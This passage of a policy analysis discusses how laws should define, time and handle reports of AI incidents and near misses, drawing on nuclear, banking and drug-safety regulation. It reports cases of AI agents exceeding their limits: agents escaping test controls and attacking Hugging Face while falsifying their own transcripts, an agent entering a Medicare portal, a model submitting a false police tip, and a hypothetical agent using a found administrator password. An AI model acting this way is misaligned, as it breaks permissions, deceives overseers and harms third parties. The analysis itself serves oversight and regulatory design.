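Opponents of reporting near misses reasonably object that there may be too many of them and that nobody has agreed on what counts as one. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope and observes that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. It says the law's reports will give lawmakers the information they need to write better rules. That plan is reasonable, but it won't work if the most informative events fall below the reporting threshold.

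The best evidence of how many reports to expect comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A broader definition would catch more, but if five companies each reported 80 events a year, the authority would receive about eight reports a week, which a small office could read.

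A careless definition could quickly increase the number of reports. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. If 1% of 20,000 agents each tried one forbidden web address, a rule that counted every attempt would produce 200 reports from a single test. Linked actions by many agents should therefore count as one event.

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Almost any fault presents a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of something, so the federal near-miss definition is too loose for a law with penalties. LawAI suggests that near misses should count in the EU if they indicate a material increase in systemic risk, but that test requires the same kind of judgement that LawAI criticises in SB 53. For California, it proposes a catch-all for near misses and other events that the developer itself considers important to public safety, health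 or national security. That is clear enough for the developer, but it would not have covered the signs of May and June, because OpenAI's leaders did not see their significance.

### How the nuclear regulator ranks near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with this problem since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event that could have led to a serious accident. The Commission estimates the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what went wrong. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

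Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails 3% of the time, and if both fail, the staff don't restore power in time in 5% of cases. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.000045

or 45 in a million, which makes the event a precursor. If one generator was already out for repair, the chance rises to

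0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015

and the event is significant. These figures are invented, and real models contain thousands of possible failures. For a fault that lasts weeks without causing an emergency, the Commission's staff calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage over that period. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. There had been no accident, but the staff later put the added risk at about six in a thousand.

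The rules require plant operators to report observable events, such as an emergency shutdown or the failure of a safety system, without first calculating the danger. The Commission's staff then work out how dangerous each event was. In the 2010s, operators filed a few hundred such reports in a typical year, and roughly a dozen events turned out to be precursors. Because the rule is simple, operators can tell what they must report, and the staff's ranking keeps the important reports from getting lost.

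No one can calculate such a number for AI. Engineers know the main ways a reactor core can overheat and have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. An AI catastrophe could take many forms, most of which have never happened, so there are no failure rates to multiply. The models also change every few months, so last year's record may not apply to this year's models. An even bigger problem is that AI safeguards may not fail independently. Unlike a faulty pump, an agent that gets past one safeguard may use the same skill on the next. Many copies of one model may also share a weakness.

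However, a law can separate reporting from ranking without a probability. It can require developers to report observable events and let the authority judge how important they are. LawAI recommends observable categories for California too, including theft of unreleased weights, circumvention of the developer's controls and autonomous cyber attacks. As a crude substitute for a probability, the authority could count how many safeguards failed and how many were left.

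### A model clause

The following clause applies these ideas. The damage figure is a placeholder.

> A developer must report an event involving any of its general-purpose AI models, released or unreleased, if:
>
> 1. the model used a system, account or network outside the written or obvious limits of its task, without its operator's instruction;
> 2. the model disabled, evaded or falsified monitoring or records;
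> 3. anyone, including the model, copied or altered the weights of an unreleased model without permission;
> 4. the model materially contributed to a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million in damage, including to data, through a weapon, a cyber attack or a loss of control; or
> 5. a test result reached an alert level fixed in advance.
>
> Items 1 to 3 apply whether or not harm follows. They also apply to an attempt if at least one safeguard failed before another stopped it. They do not apply to conduct that testers deliberately provoked and that had no effect outside the test environment. Linked actions by several agents count as one event.

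The rule on attempts covers most near misses. Companies must report an attempt when a safeguard failed and only a later one prevented the outcome, but not the possibly millions of attempts that the first safeguard stops. Item 1 also covers an agent that obeys a criminal's hidden commands, because those commands didn't come from its operator. The clause needs to require companies to maintain reasonable detection systems, as LawAI recommends, or a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

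The Hugging Face attack clearly meets items 1 and 2, and developers could not avoid reporting it by arguing about injuries or whether the model was for sale. More usefully, the clause would also have applied in late May, when OpenAI's agents broke the rules by accessing the internet.

In a second easy case, testers ask a model to break into a practice server in a sealed test environment, and it does. It then tries to reach an outside website, but the first firewall blocks it. The developer has nothing to report under items 1 to 3, because the test provoked the break-in and no safeguard failed. If the model's score reached an alert level, item 5 would apply.

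The hard case is a coding agent that lacks permission to finish a job. It finds an administrator's password in a file an employee left open, uses it to complete the work and mentions this in its summary. Nobody told it not to, nobody is harmed and the customer is pleased. The federal guidance lists exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident. Under the clause, whether this must be reported depends on whether using the password was outside the "obvious" limits of the task. It probably was, since most employers would expect a new employee to ask first, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

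The authority should read every report of this type of event if it happens ten times a year, but ten thousand individual reports would make other reports hard to find. LawAI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services add reportable categories by regulation. The office should also be able to move a common, well-understood type of event, such as this one, from individual reports to a regular count with samples attached.

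## Setting deadlines, report contents and evidence duties

Once a law has defined which events developers must report, it has to set a deadline, the contents of the report and the evidence the developer must keep. When the countdown starts matters more than how many days it lasts, although the number of days gets most of the attention.

### The deadlines

The table follows the legal texts: Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), and the U.S. House of Representatives' text of Moran's bill.

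| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has |
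| SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition | The developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief |
| EU code | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No separate rule | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Moran's bill | 7 days | Faster, on terms the Commerce Secretary would set | The developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity has occurred |

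Legislators have both lengthened and shortened reporting deadlines. California's vetoed SB 1047 allowed 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, and SB 53 extended that to 15 days. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The EU code allows less time to report a cyber attack than a death. This suits early warning, because an attack may still be spreading, while investigators may need longer to link a death to a model.

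The states' 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. If an AI agent were out of control in a hospital's network, the 24-hour period would not begin until a patient was harmed, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth kind describes.

### What a company must know before the clock starts

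None of these rules measures its deadline from the time of the event. A company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and staff who discovered an old incident after the deadline had passed would have a reason to keep quiet.

Specifying how much the company must know before the clock starts is harder. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the version of the RAISE Act the legislature first passed started the clock when a developer learned of an incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. Governor Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the developer's "determination". Under that wording, a company could delay its deadline by not deciding whether an incident had occurred. The final text has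 both tests.

The two tests give very different deadlines for reporting the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and that conclusion surely counts as a reasonable belief. If New York's law had been in force and had covered the attack, the report would have been due on 23 July. Under a determination test alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had determined nothing until it finished its technical report on 26 August.

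US banks won the opposite change. Their regulators first proposed a 36-hour deadline that would run from when a bank believed in good faith that a serious incident had occurred. Banks objected that this was too subjective, and under the final rule the deadline runs from when the bank determines that an incident has occurred. The objection has some merit, because staff who must report every suspicion may spend the first hours of an emergency writing up false alarms. A belief test is easier to accept if companies can withdraw a mistaken report without penalty.

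A law should also specify whose knowledge starts the reporting clock. At OpenAI, one team saw signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response had still not grasped their significance in early July. If the clock starts only when senior managers know, a company gets more time whenever news is slow to reach them. California and Illinois already define a class of employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks, in order to protect them as whistleblowers. The same definition could be used to decide whose knowledge starts the clock.

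### The Medicare and Philadelphia cases

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending when it got past the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

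OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the company's account and the Guardian's reporting, adds that staff read the email the next day and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says Services Australia told the country's cyber security centre on 15 September.

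OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government had missed the breach too, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would look into why.

The second case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.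 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Hoefer counts at least three clocks in the Philadelphia case. The next table separates the time each company took to find its incident from the time it took to tell anyone. Neither case would have met the state laws' definition of an incident, so the last three rows only show how the clocks would have run if those laws had applied.

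| | Medicare | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer finds it | Mid-August, about 58 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Developer tells the organisation affected | 10 September, about 26 days after that | 7 October, 9 days after that |
| Total delay | 84 days | 81 days |
| Due date at 15 days from discovery | About 30 August | 13 October |
| Due date at 7 days | About 22 August | 5 October |
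| Due date at 72 hours | About 18 August | 1 October |

OpenAI's notice would have missed all three deadlines. Anthropic's would have met California's with six days to spare but missed the other two. A tighter deadline would have changed fairly little. Cutting it from 15 days to three would have moved the last lawful day for the Medicare notice from day 73 after the breach to day 61. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week, even California's 15-day deadline would have required notice by day 22.

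The notice would also have gone to a state office. The reporting sections of the three state laws don't require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 does advise laboratories to do so. A statute should make this a duty and require the developer to reach someone responsible for security. After the email was sent to Services Australia's public inbox, it took five days for the incident to be reported to the cyber security centre.

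### A duty to detect

If the reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, poor monitoring will not cause it to miss the deadline. Both companies took about two months or more to find their incidents, and such a rule would not have penalised them for the delay.

A duty to detect would set a deadline for looking. For example, a law could require developers to review the records of every agent run with internet access within 14 days, and to report anything they find within 72 hours. The Medicare notice would have been due by 5 July and the Philadelphia notice by 4 August, each about two months before the actual notice.

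These dates assume that the reviews would have caught both incidents. That seems likely in the Medicare case, because OpenAI eventually found the breach by reviewing its earlier activity. The Philadelphia tip would have been harder to find. The model filled in a public form without breaking into anything, so a monitor built to detect hacking could easily miss it.

Nobody can read tens of thousands of transcripts by hand, so AI models would have to do most of the reviewing, and they would miss some breaches. The duty should therefore specify which runs the company must review, by what method and how soon. A company would violate it by never reviewing those runs, but not by missing a well-hidden breach in a proper review.

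Another option is to start the reporting period when a reasonably careful developer would have found the incident. This penalises carelessness without prescribing how to detect incidents, but the developer wouldn't know its deadline until a court had decided it.

The EU code gives signatories a partial duty to look for incidents. Besides monitoring their models, they review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and they tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents. These sources help a developer learn what other people have noticed, but they would not have helped with the Medicare breach, which the government's own systems had missed.

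Lawmakers could at least require every report to give the date of discovery. Moran's bill does, but the three state laws require only the date of the incident. With both dates, an authority could compare, after a year or two, how long different developers take to notice an escape.

### Reporting in stages

A report written in the first days will be incomplete and may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues, for example, disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack. If a law requires only one report, lawmakers must choose between an early report with little in it and a thorough one that comes too late to act on. Regulators in other fields avoid this choice by requiring several reports.

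American nuclear plants report under two rules. The first, 10 CFR 50.72, requires a plant to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many less serious events. The Commission can ask the plant to keep the line open. The second, 10 CFR 50.73, gives the plant 60 days from discovery to file a written report on most of the same events. That report covers the causes, how staff discovered each failure, the consequences for safety, the planned corrections and any earlier similar events at the plant.

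The Three Mile Island accident shows why prompt notification by telephone matters. It began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regional office did not learn of it until about 7.45 a.m.

A plant can also retract its first notice if later analysis shows that the event didn't have to be reported, and plants do so fairly often. Staff who are unsure can therefore call first and check the legal requirements afterwards.

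The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies a similar idea to cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the operator sends a progress report instead and files the final report within a month of handling the incident. The authority must respond to the early warning, within 24 hours where possible, so an operator that reports quickly may get help sooner.

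The American counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires operators to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They must also send updates whenever they learn anything substantial, until the incident is over. But these duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. In September 2025, a month before that rule was due, the agency moved its target date to May 2026. In March 2026, four years after Congress passed the Act, companies still did not have to report under it.

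Part of the difficulty was that CISA's proposal would cover, by its own estimate, over 300,000 organisations. For a law covering a dozen or so AI developers, legislators could set the deadlines in the statute and avoid the wait.

The EU's code for AI models also requires reports in stages. After the initial report, signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures, so the developer partly controls when the final report is due. The nuclear rule's 60 days run from discovery, which makes that deadline harder to extend. Moran's bill requires supplementary reports as new information becomes available but sets no date for a final one. Under all three state laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but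 does not have to.

A workable schedule for AI would combine these models. The developer would send a short notice within 24 hours of a reasonable belief, a fuller account within seven days, updates every four weeks, and an analysis of the causes within 60 days of discovery, whether or not the incident was over. The main objection is that paperwork takes people away from containing the incident. A long form on the first day would do that, but the short notice could be a ten-minute telephone call.

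### What the report should contain

The state laws require very little information. Their forms have four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event arose from internal use. A developer could fill one in without naming the model, the victim or the safeguard that failed.

The EU code asks developers to report nine items. Seven belong in the initial report, including the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The other two are a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. A developer that lacks some of this information at first must record what is missing. The firm act legal describes this as a duty to report what is known.

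*AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out standard fields for incident reports, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. An authority can't count or compare incidents if every company describes them in its own way. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 also asked for common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the report NIST published in November.

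The next table spreads the most useful items over the stages.

| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| First notice | What the agent did and to whose systems; dates of the event and its discovery; whether it is still going on; the model and version; whether the victim knows; a contact who can answer questions |
| Fuller account | Chain of events; number of agents; how the developer found out; which safeguards failed and which held; steps taken so far; evidence preserved |
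| Final analysis | Root cause, with supporting records; earlier signs and similar events; whether other models share the fault; corrections, with dates; what remains unexplained |

The line about earlier signs comes from the nuclear rule. Applied to the Hugging Face attack, it would have required OpenAI to explain what its staff saw in May and June, which the voluntary outside investigation did not fully cover.

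### Keeping the evidence

An investigator can check a report only if the records behind it still exist. GovAI therefore recommends that the rules specify the data that developers must preserve. According to Hoefer, the voluntary federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and for developers to reconstruct what their agents did.

The retention period has to be longer than the time an incident can go unnoticed. TechRadar's article, by the co-founder of a security company with an interest in the subject, gives 90 days as typical for audit logs. If Services Australia kept its logs for 90 days, those of 18 June would have expired on 16 September, six days before the agency asked OpenAI for details. The EU code requires signatories to keep the documentation they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but a developer could still delete the logs of a run before anyone noticed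 a problem.

Storing the text of the logs is cheap. A run that produces a million tokens takes up about 4 megabytes, so 20,000 such runs need 80 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Privacy is a bigger obstacle. According to MeriTalk, the workshop's participants pointed to a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A law could reduce this conflict by requiring logs of training and test runs, which usually contain little customer data, to be kept for a long time and logs of customer use for a shorter period.

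Developers should also keep the logs where agents can't access them. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, so an agent's account of its actions needs checking against records from other systems.

Logs record what a model did but often not why, so investigators also need the model itself. The workshop report noted that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, an investigator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The model may no longer exist by then, because training keeps changing its weights. A preservation duty should therefore cover the copy of the weights saved closest to the incident, together with the instructions, tools, settings and test environment. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a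 trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which costs little to store. But each copy could be stolen, so the duty should end when the investigation does.

### Tracing an action to an agent

GovAI also wants more reliable agent attribution, the ability to trace an action to the agent that took it. In July, Hugging Face could not do this for the agents that attacked it.

Within a company, tracing actions to a particular agent is mostly a matter of careful record-keeping. Each agent gets its own identity and short-lived credentials, and the logs link every outside connection to a particular run and model version. With these records, a developer could tell a victim within hours whether its agents had been in a certain system at a certain time. Tracing is harder when several companies are involved, because cloud providers and resellers may hold some of the records. Participants in the NIST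 workshop wanted contracts to include commitments on incident notice and evidence.

Victims also need a way to find out whom to ask. Developers could send all internet traffic from their tests through a published set of network addresses. The Philadelphia police could then have looked up where the tip came from, if their website recorded the sender's address. However, websites could block the published addresses or treat test agents differently from ordinary visitors, which would make tests less realistic. A confidential list, held by an authority that victims could ask, would avoid most of this problem.

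Investigators could not use either list to identify an agent that had escaped its test environment and was using someone else's computer or stolen credentials. They would have to match the victim's logs against the developer's, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July, which is possible only if both sides still have their logs.

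## Setting up the body that receives and assesses warnings

A complete and timely report is useless if the people who receive it can't assess it. In 2005 Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a list of about 30 signs that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The Commission had the power to demand Madoff's records, but the staff on the case had little experience of such schemes and closed it without finding the fraud. The business collapsed three years later, and the roughly $65 billion shown on its clients' statements turned out to be fictitious.

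### From finder to defender

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) set out the fullest design for a receiving body in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviews with 66 experts. A dual-use capability is one that helps both attackers and defenders, such as skill at finding flaws in software. The design borrows from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes it only after the maker has had time to fix it.

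Reports start with "finders", who may be a developer's own testers, outside evaluators, independent researchers or government staff. Finders report to a single coordinator, ideally a government office, which sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders". Defenders are those who can reduce the danger, such as government agencies, AI companies or firms that make DNA to order. O'Brien and colleagues want a single coordinator because finders may not know whom to tell. They would divide the response among agencies because each danger needs its own specialists. The Department of Health and Human Services, for instance, would lead a working group on biological weapons, and CISA would lead one on cyber attacks.

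They recommend ranking reports by urgency with an adapted version of a system that CISA uses for software flaws. Its main levels are "Track" (keep watching), "Attend" (bring in supervisors) and "Act" (involve the organisation's leaders and respond as soon as possible). They prefer this to the better-known severity score out of 10, partly because a score doesn't always help people decide what to do. The labels still need definitions, since one official might take "high" impact to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. If a threat could kill hundreds of people, the president and the National Security Council would also be told.

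In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure so that operators can fix them. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have almost no effect.

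That good outcome depends on the year's head start. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, a warning gives defenders extra time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. They would therefore give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. A law based on this design should set a date when secrecy ends by default. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the fixing of software flaws, normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Preparing for a biological danger could take much longer, so an AI authority might start with a longer period and have to justify any extension in writing.

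The design works less well for escaping agents. No existing agency is clearly responsible for model autonomy, so the coordinator's own staff would lead that working group. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if a model gets out of control, the developer may be the main defender. If OpenAI had reported the signs of May 2026, the coordinator would have sent the warning back to a company whose leaders had missed the signs' significance. The coordinator would have helped only if its staff could see that the signs were serious and persuade OpenAI to look again.

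O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, staff would have an average of three or four working days for each one. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI on that one incident, so the office could study only a few incidents that closely.

### Dangers that build up across companies

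In his July 2026 proposal, Mehta keeps this structure and adds a second purpose. The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks could each look sound while all were exposed to the same risks. Regulators responded with "macro-prudential" rules, which target risks to the financial system as a whole. Mehta wants similar rules for the models that AI companies use internally.

His scheme has two layers. The first is a clearinghouse, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would receive reports and the federal AI standards centre would assess them. The second is four groups of defenders who would respond to the reports, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Company staff could serve on these groups but would have to step aside when their employer's report came up.

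The other layer sets safety requirements that rise with a model's measured risk, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. The measurements include how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. Mehta would also track how fast capabilities are rising across the largest companies, and tighten the requirements during a surge.

The most useful addition for early warning is the search for links between companies' reports. The coordinator would investigate if the same jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) worked on models from two companies within one reporting period, or if several companies' models passed a danger threshold at about the same time. The cause might be shared training data, a common cloud provider or the same test software. A single company would probably miss the pattern because it sees only its own results.

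Some of these matches would be coincidences. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of passing a certain threshold in any quarter, independently of the others. The chance that at least two pass it in the same quarter is

1 − 0.9^5 − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4 ≈ 0.08

or about one quarter in twelve. A match should therefore prompt a closer look and not an automatic response. Mehta concedes that the measurements for a proper version don't exist yet, and that banking needed decades of reporting before regulators could measure such links. He also calls his choice of agencies a hypothesis, because neither has the power to require these reports.

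### The bodies that exist

| Body | Powers | Staff or money | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reviews reports and may forward them; the attorney general enforces the law | SB 53 sets no amount | First yearly summary due in 2027 |
| New York's DIGIT office | Reviews reports, registers large developers and makes rules | Fees from registered developers | None yet, as the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
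| EU AI Office | Demands documents and tests models; the Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | OpenAI notified it of the Hugging Face attack |
| CAISSI, the federal AI standards centre | Tests models if companies agree | $10 million a year | Has stopped publishing its research |
| Gold Eagle | Screens reports of software flaws but can't order anyone to fix them | Existing agency resources | No figures at its launch |

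California's office has some of what a good coordinator needs. It runs a 24-hour warning centre and houses the state's cybersecurity centre. But it deals mainly with fires, floods and earthquakes, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model. It may pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government, but it doesn't have to.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) benefits from its link to New York's Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of examining banks. Fees also make its budget less dependent on yearly bargaining in the legislature. However, an office funded by a handful of companies may hesitate to upset them.

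The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers behind it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office formal alerts, so the office doesn't have to wait for a company to report.

The federal centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is short of money and stable leadership. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that handling reports would cost $8 million, which would take up four-fifths of CAISSI's budget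 and leave little for testing models.

None of the five appears to have published how many warnings about AI models it has received or what it did with them. This is understandable in California and New York, where the systems are new. But the EU's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, so the AI Office could reasonably publish at least a count.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the closest thing the federal government has to a working AI clearinghouse, although it handles flaws in ordinary software, not the behaviour of AI models. AI now finds such flaws faster than people can check and fix them. The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). At its launch on 14 July, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports but did not say how many.

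It was unclear at first who was in charge of Gold Eagle, the Trump administration's AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

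The law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) contrasts the broad coordination system that the administration described in July with the much smaller one that CISA described a month later. CISA's version is software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating fixes, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

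Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive doubted that even the smaller version had enough staff. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said CERT/CC, which receives the cases from VINCE, does not have enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. Alex Stamos, another security executive, saw no need for the clearinghouse and would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump. But Moussouris thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. The government also knows more than most companies about what foreign hackers want, so it can advise them on which flaws to fix first.

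Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers AI models for finding software flaws, shows how checking becomes the bottleneck. By October 2026, after about six months, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). At that rate, about 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if no more were found. One outside researcher counted 217 fixes by November. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

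An AI incident office would receive far fewer reports, perhaps a few hundred a year, but each could be harder to check because an agent's misbehaviour is harder to reproduce than a software flaw.

### Finding a pattern among reports

Drug regulators have decades of practice finding patterns that can't be seen in any single report. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Governments responded by setting up systems to collect reports of suspected side effects. Regulators search these reports for "signals", signs that a drug may be causing a particular effect.

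Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they can't calculate how often it causes harm. One solution is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which needs only the reports. Applied to AI, it would compare the share of reports on one family of models that mention a behaviour with the share for all other models.

| | Reports that mention the behaviour | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
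| Model family under review | a = 12 | b = 88 |
| All other models | c = 30 | d = 970 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (12/100) / (30/1,000) = 4

The behaviour is therefore four times as common in reports on this family as in reports on the others. The usual threshold for an alarm is a ratio of 2. Regulators also want at least three cases and a statistical test showing that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, which these invented figures would easily pass.

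Evans, Waller and Davis introduced these criteria in 2001 and tested them on British reports about 15 new drugs. Of the 481 signals they found, about 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% (80 signals) needed further investigation. A high ratio is therefore a reason for an expert to read the reports, not proof that the drug is dangerous.

There are not yet enough reports on frontier AI for this method. Suppose an authority has 8 reports on one model family and 92 on all the others, and the behaviour appears in 1 of the 8 and 3 of the 92. The PRR is (1/8) / (3/92), or about 3.8, which is almost the same as before, but it depends on a single report, without which it would be zero.

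The reports must also be comparable. Drug regulators have tens of millions of reports worldwide. They classify side effects with a standard medical dictionary, so reports from two doctors who describe the same rash differently are counted together. AI developers have no such shared vocabulary. Models also change far more often than drugs. An authority that treats every version as a new product may never collect enough reports on any of them, but if it groups versions together, it may miss a fault that appeared in the latest one.

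The ratio would miss some problems even with plenty of data. If the developer in the first example filed another 200 reports about trivial faults, the behaviour would appear in 12 of 300 reports and the PRR would fall to 1.3, below the alarm level. Many defensive reports can therefore hide a signal as well as waste the staff's time. The ratio also misses anything that affects all models equally. If the behaviour rose to 12% of every company's reports, the PRR would be 1. An authority would therefore also need to watch the totals over time to detect the kind of shared danger that worries Mehta.

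With a few hundred reports a year, the staff can read all of them. For each one, they should ask whether any other company has seen the same thing.

### Theft, capture and political pressure

A central store of warnings would attract hackers. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that hackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" by breaking into VINCE. An AI authority's files could be just as valuable to them, because the files would describe how agents had beaten companies' safeguards. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, held security plans for chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but the break-in shows that even a cyber defence agency can't guarantee that such files are safe.

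O'Brien and colleagues propose limiting the damage by collecting as little as possible. Developers would leave the model's architecture, training data and training methods out of their reports, because the coordinator can sort reports without them. An authority could also leave the most detailed evidence with the developer and inspect it there, as long as the developer had a duty to preserve it.

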